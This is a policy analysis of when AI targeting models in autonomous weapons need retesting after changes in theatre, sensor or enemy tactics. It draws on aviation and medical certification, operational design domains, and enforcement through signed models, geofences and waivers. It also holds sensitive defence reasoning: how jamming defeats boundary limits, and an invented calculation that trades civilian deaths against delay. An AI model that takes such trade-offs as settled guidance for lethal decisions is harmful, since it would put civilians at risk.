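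The law has had less effect on the changed product rule itself. One section led to a review of the rule, and the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) made 14 recommendations. The committee added 28 more in July 2026, but in August the rule still contained the same three tests of significance. In June, the FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026) proposed amending other airworthiness standards. The agency wants fewer exemptions and special conditions and faster certification of new and changed products, and it expects safety to stay the same or improve.

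### Applying aviation's approach to weapons

An aircraft manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that neither sells nor flies the aircraft. Under Directive 3000.09, the officials who decide whether a weapon needs another review belong to the department that wants to use it. Their closeness to operations may help them understand the weapon, but it also exposes them to pressure to field it.

Aviation investigators also publish what they learn from failures. The Ariane board reported about six weeks after the rocket exploded, in enough detail for engineers elsewhere to look for the same fault in their own software. By contrast, the public knows of the Air Force's 2021 targeting test only through a general's remarks.

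Aircraft certification is also slow. Certifying the 737 MAX took nearly five years, and under the changed product rule an application to change an airliner normally stays valid for five years. A force that enters a new theatre may have days or weeks to retest a targeting model. Test results in civil aviation, as in medicine, also stay valid longer than those for a targeting model, because no enemy adapts to defeat the product that was tested.

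Aviation also hasn't applied its rules to many neural networks. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) reported in *ML meets aerospace* that commercial aircraft contained no AI components and that existing aerospace standards did not directly fit machine learning, though the European Union's aviation agency was drafting guidance. Aviation's record therefore supports checking assumptions and limiting use, but it can't show how well either practice would work for a targeting model.

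Reviews of weapons would depend on candour as much as aircraft certification does. An aircraft manufacturer proposes how to classify its own change, and the FAA can judge only what it is told or finds out. A weapon's programme office likewise knows which images its developers used for testing, and it has a reason to describe a new theatre as routine if that avoids another review. A reviewer who receives only a summary can't tell that the test images contained no trees. Access to the images and a record of the conditions in which they were taken would let the reviewer check, which a stricter definition of "significant" would not.

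## Can the conditions of valid use be written down?

A pilot can look up an aircraft's limits in its flight manual. A commander would similarly need a written operating envelope for a targeting model, setting out the conditions in which people can rely on its test results. Engineers who build self-driving cars have long written such documents, which they call operational design domains (ODDs).

An ODD for a car covers conditions such as road types, speeds and weather, according to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023). Suppose a car may drive itself only on motorways, below 60 kilometres an hour, by day and in dry weather. If it starts to rain, the car has left its ODD, even though it is still on the same road. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* points out that real definitions are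 often ambiguous, which makes it hard to check whether a dataset contains the conditions they list. For instance, it may be unclear whether "dry weather" includes times when the road is still wet after rain.

### How aviation adapts the idea

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea to machine learning in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole system has to work, while the operational design domain (ODD) covers those for the learned component, which consists of the model and the software that prepares its inputs.

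The operational design domain (ODD) is more detailed than the operational domain and often narrower. If a brigade's drones have to find vehicles by day and by night but only daytime images are available for training, the developers can restrict the model's ODD to daylight and have analysts find vehicles at night. The ODD also needs entries that a brigade's planners would not think of, such as the camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes. Occasionally developers make the ODD wider than the operational domain in some respect, because training on a wider range improves the model.

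Developers then collect data to match the ODD. EASA wants the data to cover the whole domain (completeness) and to include examples in roughly the proportions that occur in use (representativeness). To check completeness, developers can divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into small boxes, and count the data points in each box. Specialists also review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. For images, EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background.

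Developers still have to work out much of this for themselves. Werner (2026) finds in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into a specification for its learned part. Stefani (2026) describes a gap between the operational design domain (ODD), which is often "a mere list", and a practical demonstration that tests have covered it.

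The guidance is not yet binding either. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA listed the first proposal but no second one. The agency had also proposed a third issue of its concept paper, covering more kinds of AI and operations with no human user present, and comments on it closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). The AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use, so these rules would not bind an armed force, but a force could still use the method.

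### The method of Kaakai and colleagues

The most detailed account of how to write an ODD for aviation is *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023), by engineers at Thales, Airbus and elsewhere. Its method starts with choosing three kinds of parameters. Environmental parameters include temperature, snow, dust and brightness. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and angle. System health parameters record whether the system must still work with, say, a worn part or a failed sensor.

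Developers then set a range for each parameter and, where it matters, record how often each value occurs. They also record relations between parameters, because the real domain usually excludes some combinations of values that the ranges allow.

Finally, Kaakai and colleagues sort data by its position in the domain. They use a model that helps an aircraft take off at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

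| Kind of data | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Well inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
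| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at sea level |
| Inlier | Outside the domain, but inside it on record because of an error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the domain on paper, but different because of a parameter that nobody listed | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in warmer air than in the training data |

The model has to work correctly on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases. Developers keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of its training data. When the model is in use, the surrounding software should catch outliers before they reach it.

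The example also shows two ways an envelope can change. The component had to cover airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but the engineers had too little data from such places, so they limited the model's own domain to sea level and above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off. Developers who learned this only after the component was in service would have to exclude cargo aircraft or extend the range to Mach 0.5 and test it.

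According to Jahn (2025), the method contributes to an industry standard that was still in draft in August 2025. The standard's first version is meant to cover only models that do not change during use.

### A hypothetical envelope for a drone's targeting model

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) presents an operational design domain (ODD) for a camera system that detects drones, and it comes fairly close to what a targeting model would need. The researchers used scenarios from domain experts to list environmental conditions, moving objects such as drones and birds, and fixed scenery such as the landscape and the sun. They gave each object attributes, including drone type and the sun's position in the sky.

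The table below does something similar for an invented model that recognises armoured vehicles in pictures from a drone's colour camera.

| Parameter | Tested range | How a unit could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude above ground | 80 to 300 metres | Laser altimeter, or satellite position and a terrain map |
| Viewing angle below horizontal | 30 to 70 degrees | Angle of the camera mount, corrected for the drone's tilt |
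| Sensor | One camera and lens, with one version of the image software | Equipment record and settings file |
| Light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Calculation from date, time and place |
| Ground cover | Fields and scrub, with trees over at most 20 percent of the ground | Recent satellite map, checked against drone pictures |
| Snow | At most 10 percent of the ground | Drone pictures taken that day |
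| Civilian traffic | At most 20 vehicles per square kilometre | Hand count on a sample of pictures |
| Known vehicle types | Four armoured types and 30 civilian types | Intelligence reports and patrol photographs |

A staff officer could use parts of this table before anyone deploys. An almanac is enough to show that at the latitude of Helsinki, the midwinter sun climbs less than 7 degrees above the horizon. The model would therefore be outside its envelope there all day, even on bare ground, a problem that a general approval for "daylight use" would have hidden.

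The table should also record how the test images are distributed across each range. If testers collected 20,000 images but only 1 percent came from above 250 metres, they have just 200 images for the top of the altitude range, possibly of a handful of vehicles.

Armed forces already write down part of this. US programmes prepare an Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile, which describes how a force expects to use a system. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, tests should stress a system to at least the limits of that profile, and some systems beyond their normal limits. The profile resembles what EASA calls an operational domain, since it describes intended use, so the force would still need a separate record of where the model works.

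### Combinations that nobody tested

Each value in an operation can be within its range even if the combination was never tested. Suppose testers of the invented model flew at 300 metres only with the camera pointing 60 to 70 degrees down, and used shallower angles only at lower altitudes. The table would still permit 300 metres at 30 degrees, although nobody had tested the two together.

The distance from camera to vehicle is roughly the altitude divided by the sine of the viewing angle. At an altitude of 300 metres, the distance is 346 metres at a 60-degree angle and 600 metres at 30 degrees. If we ignore the change in its visible shape, a vehicle at 600 metres covers a third as many pixels as it does at 346. The model might well miss it, even though the drone is within both the altitude and viewing-angle limits.

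Untested combinations take up more of the box as parameters are added. Suppose the tested conditions fill a rounded region that just touches every side. That region fills 79 percent of the box with two parameters, but only about 8 percent with the six numerical parameters in the table. The rest of the box is untested corners. Testing every part of the box is hardly practical. If testers split each of the six ranges into three steps, they get 3⁶ = 729 small boxes. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in each would take about 218,000 error-free trials in total.

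Testers can remove some bad corners by writing down relations between conditions. In the example, they could require the camera to be within 350 metres of the vehicle, which limits the drone to 175 metres at a viewing angle of 30 degrees. EASA allows for such dependent ranges, as do Kaakai and colleagues. But Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) say in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts find these relations hard to state in advance when they involve something as complicated as weather.

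Christensen and colleagues therefore build the domain from recorded conditions. The tightest convex shape around those records would not be enough, because it can include conditions with no records. If testers had images with no snow and with full snow cover, the shape would include half-melted snow, which they never tested and which might confuse the model more than either extreme.

Instead, each recorded condition lends a score to the conditions near it. If *x* is a new condition and *xᵢ* a recorded one, and the method treats each parameter separately, the score is

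*αᵢ* = exp(−½ × the sum of [(difference in each parameter) ÷ (width for that parameter)]²)

The total score is 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…, which stays between 0 and 1. A condition counts as inside the domain if its total score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the invented model has two test flights, one at 300 metres and 65 degrees and the other at 150 metres and 35 degrees, and the widths are set to 50 metres and 10 degrees. A new flight at 170 metres and 40 degrees scores 0.81, while one in the untested corner, at 300 metres and 30 degrees, scores 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, only the flight at 170 metres would be inside the domain, without anyone having to write a rule about distance.

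The actual method sets the widths from the spacing of the data, and developers set the threshold by choosing how often the domain may wrongly exclude a valid condition. If a condition known to be invalid scores too high, the method shrinks the widths around it. Christensen and colleagues tried the method on artificial data and an aviation case. For a targeting model, a high score would show only that testers had tried similar conditions, not that the model did well in them, so testers would have to leave out of the data any conditions in which it had failed.

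### Conditions missing from the list

A model may rely on something nobody thought to record, such as the grass in the MSTAR radar images. An envelope for a radar model would probably list the radar, its angle, the vehicle types and "grassland". Another grassy field would then be inside the envelope, even though moving to one can make the model much less accurate.

Kaakai and colleagues call this kind of data a novelty and warn that monitoring during use may not detect it. If developers had known how to detect the difference, they would already have made it a parameter. Christensen and colleagues' method doesn't solve this either, because someone still has to choose the parameters that describe each recorded condition.

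One remedy is to compare the images themselves. EASA describes a function that estimates the probability that a set of images belongs to the intended domain. Developers check that it gives high values for familiar sets and low values for unfamiliar ones, without needing labels. Such a function might respond to different grass even if no one had listed grass as a condition. It might also respond to a harmless change or miss a harmful one, as happened in the experiments with distance measures. Christensen and colleagues leave learned detectors out of their method because each would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD.

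A force has reason to use both a list of conditions and a comparison of images. The list covers what a commander can plan, such as altitude and time of day, and the comparison may reveal something the list left out. Neither can guarantee that the model will work in a new environment.

### Conditions that nobody can measure reliably

Instruments measure altitude and viewing angle, but civilian presence has to be estimated from a count. If an analyst finds 50 civilian vehicles in pictures covering five square kilometres, the density is 10 per square kilometre. If the vehicles are scattered randomly, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 13, and it is wider if they travel in groups. That is precise enough to compare with the table's limit of 20. However, the count leaves out cars under trees and people indoors, and it may be wrong within hours if a road closes and traffic moves.

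A perfect count of civilian vehicles would not be enough to calculate the model's precision, which also depends on the number of enemy vehicles. The enemy tries to hide that number, so an envelope that limits expected false alarms per square kilometre is easier to apply than one that guarantees a certain precision.

Enemy adaptation is even harder to write down, because it has no natural scale. Testers can list the paint, camouflage and fittings they tried, and a patrol can photograph a tank with a new metal cage over its turret, but the enemy decides when to reveal the next change. "Known vehicle types" in the table therefore means the types known on a certain date, and the envelope should include that date.

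When a condition is hard to measure, commanders can instead limit the operation's target types, duration and area, as the Geneva expert group proposed. They can check the last two with a clock and a map. Conditions can still change within these limits, but the limits can keep a measurement useful. For example, a traffic count taken at six in the morning is better evidence for the next two hours in one district than for the next month across a province.

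A limit on area also caps the expected number of errors. At 10 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one pass over 25 square kilometres produces about 2.5 false alarms, compared with 10 over 100 square kilometres. Limiting the target type can lower the false-alarm rate itself, because a model restricted to tanks does not have to tell military trucks from civilian lorries, which may look almost the same from above. These calculations still need an error rate that is accurate for the district, so limits on time and area work best alongside an envelope of tested conditions.

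### Secrecy

An enemy who read the invented envelope would learn to move tanks when snow covers more than 10 percent of the ground. A force that kept to the envelope would then have to find those tanks without the model, but the model would not cause wrong strikes in the snow. It would be worse if the enemy used the published ranges to search for conditions inside them where the model still fails, because the force would have no written reason to stop using the model.

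A force could publish the list of parameters in the envelope, most of which any engineer could guess, and classify the ranges. This would only partly protect the limits. If drones stop striking after every snowfall, the enemy can work out why, and it may also capture a drone or try different tactics until one works.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the envelope harder to find. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) acknowledges the conflict between military secrecy and transparency, and recommends protocols that protect sensitive information but disclose enough for accountability. For an envelope, that could mean giving the ranges, test images and record of failures to independent reviewers with security clearance.

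The people who use the weapon also need to know the ranges. The Patriot crews of 1991, for example, needed to know how many hours they could run the system before restarting it. If a brigade's staff are told only that an envelope exists, they cannot judge whether the next morning's snow has put the model outside it.

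## What should each kind of change trigger?

A brigade's staff can use a written envelope to tell when conditions have moved outside the tested ranges. They still need a rule for how much to test and whether to keep using the weapon until testing is finished.

In a hypothetical case, an army has a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its model recognises armoured vehicles in infrared images, and the drone can attack without an operator approving each target. Testers tried it in summer in a dry, sparsely populated region, and senior officials approved it. The army then sends it to a wooded, populated region in winter. A few weeks later, technicians replace its infrared camera with a newer type. Finally, the enemy repaints its tanks and fits metal cages over their turrets.

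The table shows what each set of rules would require after each change. The medical and aviation rules don't cover weapons, so those columns are analogies.

| Change | Pentagon directive | Medical-device approach | Aircraft approach | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to populated woodland in winter | Owner monitors and decides whether to test more; probably no new senior or legal review | No new submission if the cleared use covers both places | No use outside the written limits until the regulator extends them | Whether use may continue before anyone has tested the model there |
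| New infrared camera | Tests of critical safety features and a legal review; senior review only if the weapon now falls outside its approval | New submission if the camera could significantly affect performance, unless an approved plan covers it | New evidence for the camera and everything it affects, usually under existing standards | Whether an outside regulator must accept the evidence |
| Enemy alters its vehicles | Owner monitors and decides whether to test more; probably no new approval | No new submission unless developers retrain the model | No new certification, but the regulator can order action once it knows of a danger | Who must act when nobody has changed the product |

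The approaches differ most over the move to the forest, which probably harms the model's performance most, judging by the radar tests. Yet the medical approach would let the army use the munition there immediately. Aviation's approach would bar its use there, but only if its manual already included limits on snow and woodland.

Under the directive, a new camera is a modification and needs a legal review, which the move to the forest probably does not. But the Department of Defense did not list sensors among the differences that can require a new senior review. A new camera can therefore require one only if it leads to a listed change, for example because developers retrain the model on the new images. A military service that is unsure whether a weapon needs senior review can ask the directive's working group.

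### A graded scale

A rule could instead depend on how much of the old evidence still applies, regardless of who caused the change. The scale below takes this approach. It draws on practice in the three fields and on the test results for changed conditions, and no government or test body has adopted it.

| Response | When it applies | What testers do | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with monitoring | Conditions, and their combination, lie inside the tested envelope | Record inputs and labels, and check a random sample | Normal |
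| Spot check on local data | Conditions lie inside the envelope, but the images or the number of alerts look unusual | Label about 80 targets and 300 civilian vehicles | An operator approves each target |
| Partial retest | One known condition lies outside the envelope and the rest of the evidence still applies | Test that condition in combination with the others | Only where the old results still apply |
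| Full revalidation | Several conditions change at once, one change alters every image, or the model fails a smaller test | Measure all error rates again | None without an operator's approval of each target |
| New senior and legal review | The mission or type of target changes, or error rates exceed what the approval assumed | Give reviewers the new results and the test images | None until officials approve |

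The move to the forest puts season, ground cover and civilian traffic outside the tested ranges all at once, so it calls for full revalidation. It may also require a new legal review. If the lawyers assumed that the munition would encounter few civilian vehicles, they need to see its winter error rates before it attacks on its own in the forest.

The new camera also requires full revalidation, because it alters every image. Testers can do this fairly quickly by mounting the old and new cameras on the same drone. Each vehicle they identify then gives them a labelled image from each camera, and any difference in the results is unlikely to come from the weather or the traffic.

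The altered tanks need only a partial retest at first. Neither the model nor the civilian traffic has changed, so the winter false-alarm rate still holds unless the enemy has also put out decoys. Testers can copy the paint and cages onto a few vehicles and measure how many the model finds. But if it misses them and developers retrain it, the false-alarm rate may change too. A model that has learned to recognise tanks under metal cages might start to label lorries with roof racks as tanks. Retraining therefore requires full revalidation.

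A spot check can reveal a large fall in average performance, but it is a poor way to find rare, severe failures. The Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing AI explains that unacceptable results may occur intermittently throughout a model's operating envelope, not just at its edges. It therefore recommends using different methods to measure average and worst-case performance. For the worst case, testers can use software that searches for inputs on which the model fails and uses each result to choose the next test. The existing tools for this need an accredited simulation, so a force without one for the winter forest could not run that part of the revalidation.

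### What test bodies and advisers have proposed

The closest official equivalent is the Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing. It requires each programme manager to plan how to sustain an AI system after fielding, including "the criteria that will trigger" new operational tests. The programme's test strategy must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change, and include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment.

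Together, these requirements cover all three changes in the example. They also apply to AI systems in general, so they could cover a model that only marks tanks on an analyst's screen, which the directive on autonomous weapons may not cover. But the manual lets each programme write its own criteria, so one office could require new tests after any move to woodland while another waits until the model has visibly failed.

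The other main proposal comes from the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee study for the US Air Force. The committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that safety-critical or mission-critical systems should pass a short operational test, or "mini-OT", before forces receive any substantive update. Testers could run it in a simulation, and the amount of testing would depend on the size of the update.

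This proposal would cover a retrained model but not an unmodified munition sent to the forest. The committee called it a certainty that models in use will meet conditions missing from their training data. It proposed fitting weapons with instruments that record the model's inputs and outputs, and retraining and retesting continually. The National Academies also recommended that the Air Force develop standard test protocols for the main risks of AI, which would make it easier to compare criteria across programmes.

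The committee expected later versions of a model to need shorter tests than earlier ones. That is reasonable if developers change the model less each time, but many small changes can add up. The FDA's practice of comparing each new version with the last one it cleared would guard against this.

Other proposals deal mostly with the lower end of the scale. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from a Pentagon toolkit for responsible AI, calls for continuous monitoring of drift, changes in operational context, and the people who use a system, who may make mistakes or lose skills. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, urge the Pentagon to treat testing as a process instead of a single event. They work for MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation that supports the Pentagon's developmental test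 office.

GAO has similarly recommended that the Pentagon's test policy require repeated rounds of testing and digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### Fixed lists or measured thresholds

A list of triggers, such as "snow" or "new camera", is easy to apply before a deployment, when nobody has local images. It also leaves less room for argument than a word like "substantially". But a list treats all changes with the same name alike, even though their effects can differ widely, as the effects of changes in viewing angle did in the radar tests.

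A measured threshold, such as a five-point fall in the detection rate, ties retesting to actual performance. However, testers can't apply it until they have labelled enough images, and someone who wants to avoid a retest can collect too few. The threshold works better combined with a list of changes. A listed change would trigger at least a spot check, and the measured error rates would then determine whether the force has to do more. Under the directive, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief already oversees research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons.

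### Expiry dates or event triggers

An event trigger works only if somebody notices the event, and an enemy may change its camouflage gradually. An expiry date forces a new test even when nobody has noticed a change.

Suppose a hidden change is equally likely on any day and only scheduled tests can reveal it. With a test every 90 days, it will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. Testing every 30 days cuts this to 15 days but takes three times as many tests. It therefore makes sense for test results to expire sooner when they cover things that change quickly. Results for the enemy's vehicles might expire after a month of fighting, while results for bare ground in summer could last for years if the sensor and the model stay the same.

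### Tests approved in advance

Winter comes at a known time of year, so an army could agree on its winter test in summer. Officials would approve the method, the sample size and the pass marks before anyone saw a result, as in an FDA change control plan. The army could also collect images of its own vehicles on snowy ground elsewhere, so that testers would need only a smaller check in the theatre.

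Advance approval would also help forward units. The National Academies committee pointed out that many of them will lack the bandwidth to send data home for retraining, and may have to retrain and retest models in the field. With an approved protocol, they could do this without inventing their own standard under pressure. Retesting need not be slow. One developer built a test system for Project Maven that cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, although it measured only the model's accuracy in isolation.

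Officials can approve a procedure in advance for the next time an enemy alters its vehicles, even though nobody can predict how. The procedure can specify who photographs the altered vehicles, who copies the alterations and how soon the results are due. The Department of Defense manual also calls for testers to keep enlarging their independent test set. If they add each winter's images, the next deployment to a snowy forest may fall inside the envelope.

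### Who has to prove what

Evidence is scarcest just after a change, so the outcome often depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose testers in the forest have labelled 20 tanks and the model found 17 (85 percent). At 95 percent confidence, they can conclude only that the true detection rate is above about 66 percent, or that it is below about 96 percent. That is too little evidence for the munition's supporters to prove that it finds at least 80 percent of tanks, or for its critics to prove that it has fallen below its old rate of 90 percent.

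Under the directive, the burden of proof shifts once a weapon is fielded. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the weapon has been adequately tested, so those who want to use it have to produce evidence. After fielding, commanders may keep using it while the owner works out whether a change requires more testing, so in practice those who want to stop its use have to show that something is wrong. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch counts this waiver among the policy's significant loopholes, though it does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and monitoring.

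There is a case for putting the burden of proof on those who want to stop a weapon that defends people under attack, because the people it protects may die within minutes if it is switched off. For a weapon that searches for targets in a populated area, the case for putting the burden on its users is stronger, because they hold the test images and engagement records, and nobody can undo a wrong strike.

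Instead of grounding the weapon, a force could also keep using it until the tests are finished, with an operator deciding whether to attack each target. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. An operator still decides whether to attack each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Operator approval would help only if the operators can recognise the model's mistakes.

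### Weighing errors against delay

The directive accepts that there is a trade-off. To the Department of Defense, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it does not mean never firing. One way to make the trade-off explicit is to compare the harm from using a doubtful model during testing with the harm from pausing it. A pause does less harm if

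chance that performance has fallen × rise in error rate × engagements before testing ends × harm per error > days of delay × harm per day

The following numbers for the winter forest are invented. An error here means a strike on something other than a target.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that performance has fallen | 60% |
| Rise in error rate | 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25% of strikes |
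| Engagements before testing ends | 40 (4 a day for 10 days) |
| Harm per error | 2 civilian deaths |
| Days of delay | 10 |
| Harm per day of delay | 0.5 soldiers' deaths |

Continued use would cause 0.6 × 0.20 × 40 × 2 = 9.6 expected deaths from the rise in errors. The pause would cause 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected deaths. On these numbers the army should pause, as it should whenever the chance of a fall is above 31 percent. If the munition were defending a base and each day without it led to two deaths, the pause would cause 20 deaths, and the army should keep using it while testers worked.

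The length of the tests doesn't change which death toll is larger, because deaths from engagements and from delay both grow daily. The comparison is between 0.96 deaths a day and 0.5. Slow testing is therefore not a reason to avoid a pause, though faster testing reduces the harm either way. This assumes that testers do the same work whether or not the munition is in use. If the army keeps using the munition without testing it, the errors continue after the tenth day, when the harm from a pause would have ended.

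The same numbers support starting with a small test. Suppose that the army pauses for two days for a spot check that detects a real fall 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It stays paused for the other eight days only if the check finds a fall. The expected harm is then:

- 1 death from the two-day pause
- 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.92 from the longer pause after a correct warning
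- 0.6 × 0.2 × 12.8 = 1.54 from errors after the check misses a real fall
- 0.4 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.08 from the longer pause after a false alarm

The total is about 4.5 deaths, compared with 5 from pausing for all ten days and 9.6 from carrying on.

### What the calculation leaves out

In this example, errors harm civilians, while delay harms the force. The calculation counts civilian and military deaths equally, but the officers who choose its numbers command the soldiers. A commander who counted a civilian's death as half a soldier's would get a weighted total of 4.8 deaths from continued use and 5 from the pause, and would keep using the munition. The same commander could reach that result less openly by putting the chance of a fall at 30 percent instead of 60. People in the forest's villages could not challenge either the weighting or the estimate.

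This division of harm doesn't always hold. When a weapon protects a town from missiles, delay also harms civilians. When a model misses enemy tanks, the errors harm the side using it. A force therefore has a strong reason to investigate missed tanks promptly, but less reason to look for wrong strikes on strangers. This supports the directive's monitoring rule, which focuses on unintended engagements.

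The law of war also sets limits that the calculation does not include. If the munition can't be directed at military targets in the forest, using it there is unlawful, no matter how serious the consequences of a delay would be.

Some of the inputs are hard to define, even for an honest commander. At its old error rate of 5 percent, the munition would have caused four civilian deaths in ten days. A pause prevents those deaths too, so they have to be subtracted from the harm caused by delay. That harm also depends on what the force uses instead. If it switches to unguided artillery, the artillery might kill more civilians than the model's mistakes would have.

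Averages also don't show whether errors are clustered. Every munition with the same software can make the same mistake, so errors may come together, for example as a dozen strikes on the same type of bus in one morning. The expected number of deaths could be the same as for scattered errors, but the army would have much less time to notice the fault and stop.

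## Can limits on use be enforced in war?

A rule that bars a munition from attacking on its own in a snowy forest has to hold even when a crew under pressure wants to launch. An armed force can build such a limit into the weapon or write it into plans and orders, and it can have outsiders check compliance.

### Limits built into the weapon

Area and time are the easiest limits to build in. Before launch, planners load a finishing time and the corners of a permitted area, and the drone compares them with its clock and position. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons already requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those constraints must stop or ask an operator.

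The weak point of a geographic boundary is the drone's position estimate, which usually relies on satellite signals that an enemy can jam or imitate. Without those signals, the drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the error grows as it flies. If the error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone may be 200 metres from its calculated position after 20 kilometres, so planners would have to keep it 200 metres inside the boundary. In a square of 5 by 5 kilometres, that margin takes up about 15 percent of the area.

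Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it can no longer determine its location. The enemy can protect its tanks with a jammer if the drone breaks off its attack, but letting it carry on means that jamming removes the limit on where it can attack. Asking an operator would be better than either, but the same jamming may have cut the radio link.

Snow can fall inside a permitted area, so the weapon would have to check its conditions as well as its location. Software can read the camera's serial number and settings and calculate the height of the sun exactly, but a detector for snow cover will make mistakes. Suppose one flight in 20 is outside the tested conditions, and the detector catches 95 percent of those flights but wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest. In 1,000 flights, it would refuse about 48 correctly and about 48 wrongly. A crew that finds half the refusals to be mistakes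 will probably look for a way round the check. In 1991, US commanders would not even fit data recorders to their Patriot missile systems, because they feared the recorders might shut the systems down.

A lock that stops units from loading unapproved models is more dependable. The approving office calculates a short code from the model file and signs it with a secret key. The weapon recalculates the code and won't load the file if the signature doesn't match. Changing even one of the model's parameters causes a mismatch. But the lock doesn't stop the old desert model from running in a forest, because its signature is still valid, and it can delay a unit that needs a signature from home for a better model. Along with the model, the office could sign an expiry date and the ranges of conditions in which the model was tested. The weapon would then require an operator's approval for each target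 once conditions fell outside those ranges or the date passed.

### Plans, crews and commanders

Before a flight, planners can compare the forecast, the map and the drone's settings with the tested envelope, but this check is only as reliable as their data. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility early in the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. Snow maps and traffic counts can go out of date much faster than a list of buildings.

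Commanders can issue a rule for crews within hours, but a misunderstanding can quickly undo it. In 2003, a rule kept Patriot launchers on standby while their computers stayed in automatic mode, so one ambiguous order was enough to undo the rule. A rule that relies on crews is safer if the equipment is also set so that one mistaken order can't fire it.

A commander's signature makes one person answerable for using a weapon outside its tested conditions. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. The official also said that a human is always in the loop, which doesn't fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

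Accountability gives a commander a reason to ask for test results, but it doesn't ensure that the tests have been done. The officer who approves the weapon's use may also command the brigade that urgently needs it. A force could instead require approval from someone outside the brigade. The directive sets a precedent by requiring commanders to get specific approval from senior officials before they use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

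### Testers and incident records

Outsiders need records to check whether a weapon was used within its limits. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require autonomous weapons to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it would have to transmit the record first, and jamming can prevent that. Investigators would then be missing records for some of the strikes, though they would have full records of the flights that ended without an attack. Even where a strike's record survives, nobody is likely to look it up unless someone notices that the strike was wrong.

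The Pentagon's operational test office is the main independent checker. Under the directive, it sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding and helps the weapon's owner monitor for change. The directive doesn't give it the power to take a fielded weapon out of use. Its influence comes from reporting its test results to the defence secretary, Congress and the public.

### The waiver for urgent military need

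Paragraph 4.2 of the directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review of a weapon "in cases of urgent military need". The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any of three under secretaries can request the waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers.

A waiver removes only the senior review. The weapon's owner must still test and monitor the weapon and have lawyers review it, but top officials don't check that the owner has done so.

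For years outsiders couldn't tell how often the Pentagon granted waivers. At a civil-society briefing in January 2023, an official declined to say whether any particular weapon had been through senior review, according to Human Rights Watch.

Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers under any successor to the directive, so the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 can't remove it.

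The munition in the invented winter forest made four attacks a day, a quarter of them on something other than a target. At that rate, it could have made 120 attacks, 30 of them wrong, by the 30-day deadline for the notice. The law also doesn't require the notice to include the test conditions, so members of Congress would have to ask whether those conditions resembled the theatre.

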